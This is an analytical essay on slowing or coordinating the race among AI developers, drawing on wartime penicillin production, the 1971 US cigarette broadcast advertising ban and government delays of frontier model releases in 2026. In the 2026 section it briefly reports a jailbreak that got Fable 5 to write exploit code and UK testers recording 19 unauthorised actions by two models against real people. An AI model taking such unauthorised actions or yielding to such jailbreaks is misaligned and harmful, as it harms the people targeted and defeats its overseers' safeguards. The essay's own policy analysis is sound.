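Developers may have their own doubts about inviting the government to use this act, because other parts of it let the president compel companies, and the government has already applied those parts to AI. According to the legal research institute LawAI, the Biden administration used the act to make developers report on their training and safety tests, under an order that has since been rescinded. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in their dispute over safety guardrails.

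### A shared goal and a paying customer

The larger difficulty is that penicillin makers and AI developers would want different things from an agreement. The government asked the drug companies to do something they could profit from, and helped pay for it. A developer that secretly trained a stronger model than planned would defeat the purpose of a slowdown, whereas a drug company that secretly made more penicillin than planned would have helped the programme.

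Section 708 does little to deter companies from breaking an agreement. A company that departs from an approved agreement loses its antitrust defence for actions outside the terms. But a developer that resumes racing on its own doesn't need the defence, since antitrust law doesn't prohibit competing harder. The agreement could include its own penalties, though companies would have to accept them voluntarily.

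The supervision also suits a production drive better than a slowdown. Officials could count doses of penicillin as they left the factory. In a slowdown, they would have to confirm that something wasn't happening, and a federal employee at the companies' meetings would learn little about a training run that nobody mentioned. The law does require the attorney general and the FTC to check that participants keep to the terms, and it gives them access to records of the agreement. Those checks could catch a hidden training run only if the agreement also gave embedded evaluators access to the developers' computers.

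A government could make a slowdown more like the penicillin programme by buying something that developers can supply while they wait. For example, it could rent the chips they would have used to train their next models and have researchers use those chips to test current models. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act programmes in its 2027 budget, mostly to expand industrial capacity, so large purchases under the act are plausible. But rent would cover only the chips, and developers would also want to be sure that their rivals had rented out theirs.

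## The cigarette advertising ban: a race ended by law

Like the wartime drug companies that wanted to work together to make more penicillin, the American cigarette companies sought antitrust protection. They asked for it in 1969 so that they could stop advertising on television and radio. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The ban ended a contest that no company could risk quitting by itself, but it also saved the companies money and caused most anti-smoking messages to disappear from the air.

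### Why no company stopped alone

Six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* says they rarely competed on price because taxes and tobacco made up most of their costs. Profit was about one and a half cents a pack, so a one-cent price cut would have cost a company two-thirds of it.

Cigarette companies competed through advertising instead, mostly for people who already smoked. A Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that the main purpose of television advertising "was to switch people from one brand to another". He had an obvious reason not to say it recruited new smokers, but *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999), which estimated supply and demand for cigarettes, also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban.

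Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies share a fixed market worth $100 million a year before advertising costs, and a national campaign costs $20 million. If neither advertises, each earns $50 million. If both do, the campaigns cancel out and each earns $30 million. If only one does, it takes 80% of the market and earns $60 million, while its rival earns $20 million. Each company earns more by advertising, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma between AI developers.

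From 1967, advertising also began to hurt the industry as a whole. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had a fairness doctrine that required stations to present both sides of a controversial issue. Klebe (1979) recounts in *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* that a lawyer named John Banzhaf complained that stations were showing only one side of smoking. The FCC agreed and required any station that carried cigarette advertisements to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. Doron puts the value of this free airtime at about $50 million a year.

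In the example, suppose these messages shrink the market by $10 million for each company that advertises. If both advertise, each now earns $20 million. A company that stopped alone would earn $18 million, because its rival would take 80% of the remaining market. So it would still lose money by stopping alone, even though each company would now gain $30 million if both stopped, instead of $20 million.

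Judge J. Skelly Wright described the same trap in his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He wrote that every dollar a company spent on advertising put more anti-smoking messages on the air, but companies "could not stop advertising for fear of losing their competitive position". They also had little reason to trust a private agreement. The industry's voluntary advertising code carried fines of up to $100,000 but had proved hard to enforce, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry.

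### The offer of July 1969

A 1965 law barred federal agencies from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds until July 1969. As that date approached, the FCC proposed to ban cigarette advertisements from radio and television, and the FTC proposed to require a blunt health warning in all cigarette advertising. In June, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked both agencies for another six years.

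On 22 July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, made the Senate a different offer on behalf of the industry. The companies would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970, when their main contracts expired, or as early as the end of 1969 if broadcasters released them from those contracts. They wanted an antitrust exemption in return. Wright's dissent cites Cullman's testimony at the Senate hearing as the source for this request, and Doron describes the exemption as the only condition.

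Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies feared broadcasters might sue them for collusion and claim treble damages. The broadcasters, who stood to lose about $225 million a year, had proposed phasing out the advertisements over three years. Their trade association promised to fight any antitrust exemption.

Time called the offer a "nearly unconditional surrender", but it also made financial sense for the companies. In 1968 the stockbroker Smith, Barney had told investors that a ban that year would raise earnings per share by roughly 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies, Liggett and Myers and Lorillard. The FTC's chairman also told the Senate that his agency would suspend its plan for health warnings until 1971 if the companies voluntarily stopped advertising on air.

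Congress wrote the ban into law, so each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals, and none needed an antitrust exemption. The Senate passed its version 70 to 7 in December 1969, and the president signed the final law on 1 April 1970. The FTC relied on the same distinction decades later, when the industry sought an exemption as part of a proposed settlement over smoking. Its chairman told senators in *Advertising, Marketing and Antitrust Issues in the Global Tobacco Settlement* (1998) that the basic issue was whether companies had to act jointly or could comply individually. The agency's staff had warned that the exemption might help companies raise prices together. The FTC said that about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination would go to the manufacturers as excess profit.

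The 1970 law gave the companies other benefits. It prohibited states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, and it stopped the FTC from acting on print advertising until July 1971. In exchange, the companies had to put a stronger warning on their packets. Three members of the House called the bill "sweeping carte blanche protection for a particular industry".

The court challenge to the ban came from six companies that ran radio stations. They argued that the ban violated their constitutional rights, and they lost by two votes to one in October 1971.

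### Fewer warnings on the air

Stations had been required to broadcast anti-smoking messages because they ran cigarette advertisements. In December 1970, two weeks before the ban began, the FCC's *Formulation of Appropriate Further Regulatory Policies Concerning Cigarette Advertising and Antismoking Presentations* (1970) ended the requirement that stations devote a set amount of time to the dangers of smoking. Stations could still run the messages as a public service, without giving the tobacco industry time to reply, or they could cover drunk driving or pollution instead.

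Congress had some warning of this problem. In 1969 the chairmen of both agencies told the Senate that stations should keep showing the messages, but the law did not require it. Nicholas Johnson, an FCC commissioner who partly dissented from the 1970 decision, predicted that the decision would substantially reduce the messages. He did not believe Congress had meant its ban to increase smoking by removing "the most effective device yet discovered" for reducing it.

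Cigarette consumption had fallen while the messages were on the air, even though viewers saw an average of 4.4 network cigarette advertisements for each message in January 1969. These are the Agriculture Department's figures, as Wright quoted them:

| Year | Cigarettes smoked in the US, in billions | What stations broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 549.2 | Mainly advertisements |
| 1968 | 545.7 | Advertisements and anti-smoking messages |
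| 1969 | 528.9 | Advertisements and anti-smoking messages |
| 1970 | 536.4 | Advertisements and anti-smoking messages |
| 1971 | 546.0 (projected) | No advertisements, fewer messages |

Wright blamed the recovery on the ban, but he dated the end of the advertisements to January 1970, a year too early. Consumption rose by 1.4% in 1970, while the advertisements and the messages were still on the air, so the ban can't have started the recovery, though it may have prolonged it.

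Doron reports that total sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. He contrasts this with a fall of 2.6% a year between 1968 and 1970, but that figure is for consumption per person. Total consumption fell by only about 0.8% a year from 1967 to 1970, which suggests that the population old enough to smoke was growing by nearly 2% a year. If it kept growing at that rate, consumption per person rose by less than 1% a year after the ban, which is still a reversal but a much smaller one.

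Low-tar brands also grew from less than 1% of the market in the late 1960s to about 16% in 1976. Doron thinks some people smoked more of these cigarettes because they seemed safer and contained less nicotine.

The ban probably did little to reduce smoking by itself. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (Johnson, 1988) reviews several studies that reached this conclusion, including one of 11 countries and another of 16. If advertising mainly moves smokers between brands, removing it should leave total sales about the same, while removing the anti-smoking messages should raise sales somewhat. Senator Frank Moss, a leading supporter of the ban, said its main aim was to protect young people. Doron cites a 1976 study for the American Cancer Society as evidence that more young people took up smoking after 1971.

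### Spending, profits and competition

The companies saved money at first. Doron finds that they spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, even after buying more space in newspapers and magazines. Accounts differ on how long the saving lasted. Doron writes that spending over the next five years stayed well below its 1964–71 average. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, which draws on company records made public through lawsuits, finds that spending passed its pre-ban level within five years.

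The later study had better data, so its account of the spending is probably more reliable. In its model, companies adjust their advertising to each other over time. The model attributes 74% of the increase after the ban to this competition and 26% to learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media. The law ended the race on television and radio, but the companies continued it elsewhere, and later moved money into sponsorship and branded T-shirts and caps as well.

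Studies of profits and share prices also disagree. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard 1991) compared the industry before and after the ban and found less competition and higher profits afterwards. Such a comparison can't easily separate the ban's effects from those of other changes in the early 1970s.

Event studies try to avoid this problem by checking whether share prices moved unusually on the days when investors learned about a policy. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) used this method and found that the ban had benefited the companies. *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) found no such gain. The method works best when the news is a surprise, but investors had been reading forecasts about a ban since 1968, and the chances of a ban changed with every agency proposal and vote.

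Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, studied five companies' daily share returns around 23 regulatory events between 1964 and 1971. They found significant movements, but the size of the effect depended partly on a company's market share and how much of its advertising budget went to television and radio. An industry-wide average could therefore hide gains at some companies and losses at others.

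The evidence on competition is a little clearer. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban, which fits Eckard's result. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand, which would help established brands. But smokers also became more sensitive to price, which would help cheap new brands enter the market.

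Doron argues that the ban gave the six big companies almost permanent control of the market, because a newcomer could hardly launch a national brand without television. This is plausible but hard to show, since the six already had nearly all the sales before the ban. The growth of low-tar cigarettes shows that smokers still took up new products, though the big companies sold those too.

Breakfast cereal provides better evidence that advertising bans favour established brands. Quebec banned advertising aimed at children, and *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that older, better-known cereals there took market share from newer ones.

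### When established companies gain

A legal restraint can benefit established companies by letting them all stop spending money on efforts that cancel each other out, or by taking away a tool that newcomers need more than they do. The law that contains the restraint can also block stricter rules. The cigarette companies saved money, at least temporarily, and gained protection from state regulation. They may also have gained some protection from newcomers. Doron concludes that the industry did "capture the regulation", though not the regulators.

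That conclusion is a little too strong. The companies made their offer only after the FCC had threatened its own ban, which would have saved them much of the same money. They had more influence over the terms, such as the limits on the states and the FTC. Those terms are better evidence of capture than the savings, because Congress could have banned the advertisements without including such terms.

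The same test is useful for AI, where critics make similar charges of capture against licensing. Almost any law that slowed all developers down would save them money, so the saving is little evidence of whether the law is good. A clause that cancelled state laws such as California's SB 53, or a requirement that only the richest companies could meet, would be more suspicious.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

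The ban was unusually easy to enforce because advertisements only work if people see them. Foreign companies couldn't exploit the ban, since they needed the same American stations to reach American viewers. An American limit on AI training would have neither advantage.

The cigarette companies' shift to print is a more direct warning, because AI developers could likewise respond to a limit on releases by racing on internal models, and to a cap on computing power by spending more on finding better algorithms.

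The two races differ most in what they produce. Cigarette advertising mostly moved sales from one company to another, so smokers lost little when it left the air. Better AI models can do work that earlier ones couldn't, which creates value for customers as well as revenue for developers. Suppose both companies' spending in the example doubled the market from $100 million to $200 million. Each would then earn $80 million if both raced and $50 million if both stopped. The companies would have no financial reason to ask for a ban, and a ban would deprive customers of something they wanted.

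AI developers are therefore less likely than the cigarette companies to profit from a slowdown, although they might if customers kept paying the same for models that improved more slowly. The public would also lose more from a law slowing AI development than it did from the advertising ban.

A law that slowed the race among AI developers could also do more good than the cigarette advertising ban did. The ban stopped the advertisements, but the danger came from smoking, and cigarettes stayed on sale. Much of the danger that worries AI developers comes from the capabilities they are racing to build, so slowing the race would reduce that danger more directly than the ban reduced smoking.

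## US government control over model releases in 2026

In 2026 the US government held back AI models without any new law. It dealt with one or two developers at a time, using requests, an export-control letter and a set of secret rules. By contrast, Congress ended cigarette advertising on television and radio with one law that bound every company from the same day.

### Mythos and its partners

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and kept it off general sale. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic wanted software makers to have time to prepare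 before attackers got a similar tool. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco could test the model on their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

Anthropic chose these partners itself. OpenAI had a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model, and both companies often included major business customers. Early access therefore had commercial as well as defensive value, so it mattered who chose the partners.

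Mythos also led the Trump administration to reconsider its approach to AI oversight. On its first day in office, it had scrapped a rule that made developers submit safety tests to the government. By early May 2026 it was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them. That week the government also announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

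### The June order

An early draft of the order went much further than the final version, calling for developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). Trump postponed the order shortly after speaking with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Axios reported. He told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China.

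On 2 June Trump signed a weaker order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
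- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that this secrecy could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

The order's text counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although press reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

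The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. This protects developers less than it seems to, because another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

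Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report that 9to5Mac quotes.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

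The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the suspension kept very little capability from attackers. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from that finding, though it also reports that government testers judged its safeguards extremely strong.

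The letter's legal basis was unusual. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on the department's powers to put interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national security and to require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

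Neither power clearly covers a chatbot that people use over the internet. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests it lacked that authority. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a licence rule covering every foreigner worldwide. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

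The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It removed the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power.

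### The request about GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source quoted in Hadas Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (CNN) said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

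The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. Sam Altman told staff that approval would be "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo quoted by The Decoder. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that, in practice, OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

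Over the next two weeks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman called the approval process a "collaborative back and forth" and said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in it. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

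The delay may have set OpenAI back by less than 13 days, because the company used the preview for further safety testing that it might have wanted anyway. OpenAI complied but objected to the precedent. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the preview a "short-term step" and argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

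No law required OpenAI to agree to the request, but Fable 5 had been off the market for two weeks when the preview began. Lutnick had suspended Anthropic's models, and he was one of the officials OpenAI needed to satisfy, though the request came from other offices.

### Who decided on access

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use new frontier models before general release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) links the change to a new government programme called Gold Eagle. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the CNBC report, Gold Eagle would create a central body to choose partners, and developers would need its agreement before including any in a launch. That would take away much of Anthropic's control over Glasswing and OpenAI's over Daybreak.

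A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report. The White House also said participation was voluntary.

The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's own account. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In June, two developers waited for the government's consent before selling their best models to the public, so it had approved releases in practice. The denial may still be true in a narrow sense, since no law required developers to get approval for releases in general, and choosing the partners is different from approving the public launch.

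Control over partner lists also affected foreign governments. Axios reported that the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos through Glasswing in July, though it already had an OpenAI cybersecurity model.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

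Some of those companies had helped shape the framework when the government shared a draft and industry sent back edits. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials at the August meeting did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so the companies were largely relying on memory.

Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

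- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- It leaves out open-weight models.
- During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

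Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the test results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the launch date.

The framework has no penalty for refusing a review. It relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), who added that "China doesn't care about that." Chinese developers would therefore stay outside even if the framework covered open-weight models. The exemption for these models matters more for American developers, because a review before release would be especially useful for models that can't be recalled. According to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), officials were trying to reduce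 security risks without losing the technology race to China. The exemption gives more weight to the race.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

### British testers and the autumn releases

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to a Politico story summarised in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

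This gave American defenders a head start, but it also delayed testing by an experienced outside evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In July it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards for these tests. If British testers start later, either the developer waits longer to launch or the testers have less time.

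Developers still released strong models to customers that autumn, including GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's safety policy. The White House's September accord set no release dates.

### The delays compared

| Model | Who asked | Legal basis | Length of delay | Who had access meanwhile | Did rivals face the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Nobody; Anthropic decided | None needed | Nine weeks until Fable 5, a later model with more safeguards | Glasswing partners | No, though OpenAI ran a similar programme |
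| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export-control letter | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July | No customers | No; rivals' models stayed on sale |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export-control letter | 14 days for the first approved organisations, longer for others | No customers until 26 June, then approved US organisations | Partly; GPT-5.6 also had an approved list |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | None; a request | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | About 20 approved companies at first | Partly; Mythos 5 also had an approved list |
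| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | No request reported; Google shared it before release | None known | None known | The government | A lighter version of what OpenAI faced |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models, September | White House | None; a request | For British testers only, until a US review | US reviewers | Both companies got the request |

Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

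### Did the government coordinate the race?

Most of these measures delayed individual releases. The government set no common release date and didn't make one developer's wait depend on what another did. OpenAI and Anthropic could also keep training their next models while the government examined the current ones.

The June delays reduced what OpenAI gained from the suspension of Anthropic's model, as coordination would also have done. From 26 to 30 June, neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was available to the public. Without the government's request, OpenAI could have launched a comparable model to everyone while Anthropic's was off the market. This effect may have been an accident of timing, because the government was reacting to each model as it appeared. No similar delay is publicly known for Google, Meta or xAI.

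The August framework could make the treatment of developers more equal, but equal delays wouldn't slow the race much. If three developers each release a model every ten weeks and each now waits 30 days for a review, every model arrives 30 days later, but each developer still releases one every ten weeks.

If the framework covers only the most advanced models, the leader waits while a developer slightly behind can release immediately. The delay makes a small lead less valuable, which weakens the incentive to race for it. But it also narrows the gap between competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which the leader takes fewer safety precautions when that gap is smaller.

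Reviews could also make a private agreement on pace harder to keep, because they lengthen the detection lag described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Developers would see a rival's new model up to 30 days later, unless officials told them about it.

The limit on employees' access is the part most likely to slow development. Nolan takes it to mean that a developer's own staff might not be able to use the model freely during the review. If they couldn't use it for research at all, the delay could be calculated in the same way as for Anthropic's 14-day rule. A 30-day wait would set research back by about three days if the new model makes research 10% faster, and by ten days if it makes research 50% faster. A partial limit would cause a shorter delay, and a company can avoid the limit by not submitting the model.

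### The case for acting quickly

The administration justifies its approach as cyber defence. The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping America's lead in AI. In the order, the administration also criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and calls for secure technology to reach users quickly.

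Officials had a reasonable case for acting before Congress did. Mythos appeared in April, and by June OpenAI had a model that officials considered its equal. A new law could have taken years, whereas officials could request a two-week delay within a day and drop the request once they were satisfied. They could also treat models differently as they learned more about them. A rigid rule might have kept GPT-5.6 from the public for longer.

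The defence is weaker for the suspension of Fable 5. Officials acted quickly, but if Anthropic's tests are right, they withdrew a product used by a huge number of people because of an ability that older models already had. A few days of testing might have revealed this. Release controls also did not prevent the Hugging Face breach in July, which involved an unreleased model.

The need for speed doesn't explain the secrecy either. By August officials had spent two months on the framework, and they could have published its definitions and procedures while keeping the hacking tests classified. A developer might use a published test to train a model to pass it, but that risk doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model or how long the review takes.

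### Secrecy, favouritism and leverage

People who disagree about how much regulation there should be have objected to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it secret "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which is much more sceptical of regulation, called the system a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a left-right coalition asked the White House to publish the framework.

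Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to judge. The government took Fable 5 away from everyone, let about 20 companies have GPT-5.6 and apparently didn't delay Google's model. A policy based on risk might have led to much the same treatment, because Anthropic and OpenAI had the models that worried officials most. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government was responding to risk or favouring some companies.

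Large companies gained some advantages. They saw the draft and could ask for changes, while companies that officials hadn't briefed may not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor. Developers of open-weight models worry that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. But companies outside the framework don't have to wait, and a 30-day delay hurts the leaders more than it hurts a developer with nothing to submit. The size of the large companies' advantage is therefore uncertain, though it would grow if customers began to treat a review as a sign of quality.

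A developer that disagrees with the government has little recourse. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company can challenge an export-control letter, but the Fable 5 suspension ended before July, much sooner than most lawsuits do. A request is even harder to challenge because, if the company agrees to it, there is no order for a judge to overturn.

Officials can also use informal power for political ends. Trump postponed the May draft after hearing from two technology executives whose companies it might have affected. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government equity stake with the administration. The company had just needed the administration's approval to release a model. Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year. None of this shows that officials traded a release for a favour or punished an opponent,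 but a company waiting for permission has a strong reason to avoid antagonising the officials who grant it.

Rivals could also misuse the system. Officials acted against Anthropic after another company reported a jailbreak to them. That company was apparently Amazon, which had little reason to sabotage Anthropic because it sells access to Anthropic's models and lost that business during the suspension. But a direct competitor could also report a jailbreak to hurt a rival, and it would only have to persuade a few officials.

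In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a civilian oversight bill, wants decision-making on releases moved from the national security agencies to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

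## Licensing as a way to set the pace

OpenAI waited for officials to approve GPT-5.6 without knowing what standard the model had to meet or the deadline for a decision. A licensing law would have to set both the standard and the deadline in advance. It would also apply to every developer above a set threshold, so no domestic rival could get ahead by ignoring it.

### From threshold to withdrawal

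Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed in June 2026 that the US regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A full licensing system would work in seven steps:

1. A threshold determines which models need a licence. Amodei would base it on computing power, which a developer can estimate before training starts. But the threshold becomes a worse guide as methods improve. Suppose developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes nine times the threshold today would slip under it in a little over two years.
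2. The developer files an application with its own test results and its plan for safeguards. The agency should check that the file is complete before starting the clock, or developers will file unfinished models to save a place.
3. Testers examine the model. Amodei lists four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
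4. A clock limits how long the agency can take, and the law must settle what happens when time runs out. Under a 1938 US law, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking its maker for more data. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.
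5. The agency can attach conditions to a licence. It might let only security firms use the model at first, or require reports of incidents.
6. The developer can appeal a refusal. An ordinary lawsuit could outlast the model's commercial life, so the appeal needs a deadline too.
7. The agency can withdraw the licence if a danger appears later, though this does little once a model's weights are public.

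Amodei would let the government block a model only because of the four listed risks, and wants safeguards against political favouritism.

Approval takes much longer in the industries he uses as models:

| Product | Typical time |
|---|---|
| New drug, through the whole regulatory pipeline | 7 to 8 years |
| New drug, FDA review of a finished application | About 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs |
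| New type of aircraft | 5 to 9 years |

The first figure is Amodei's, and most of that time is spent on trials in patients rather than on reading the application. An AI agency should be faster, because testers can put a model through thousands of tasks in a day. It would also need to be, because leading developers make an advance roughly every two and a half to five months. By the end of an eight-month review, a developer might already have surpassed the model one to three times.

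### Two developers and three kinds of review

Suppose developer A has a model ready on day 0, developer B has a similar one ready on day 30, and each review takes 60 days. Under the shared-date system, the agency allows releases every 90 days, starting on day 90, and developers must file at least 60 days ahead.

| System | A releases | B releases | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 days |
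| Fixed 60-day review, cases in parallel | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days |
| One reviewer, one case at a time | Day 60 | Day 120 | 60 days |
| Shared release date each quarter | Day 90 | Day 90 | None |

The fixed review period delays both models but does not change the reward for rushing, because a developer that finishes a day earlier still gets to market a day earlier.

The single reviewer makes the race worse because B has to wait for A's review to end, which doubles A's lead. If both were about to finish on the same day, whoever filed an hour earlier would get a 60-day lead, so both would have a strong reason to skip their last few tests. The agency can avoid this by hiring enough reviewers to take cases in parallel.

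A shared date makes rushing pointless for most of the quarter but very valuable just before the filing deadline. If B is ready on day 30, A loses its lead and can spend the first 30 days on extra testing without delaying its release. If B is ready on day 31, it misses the deadline and releases on day 180, 90 days after A. When the developers finish at random times, 30 days apart, a quarterly deadline falls between them one time in three. A's lead then averages a third of 90 days, the same 30 days it would have without a shared date.

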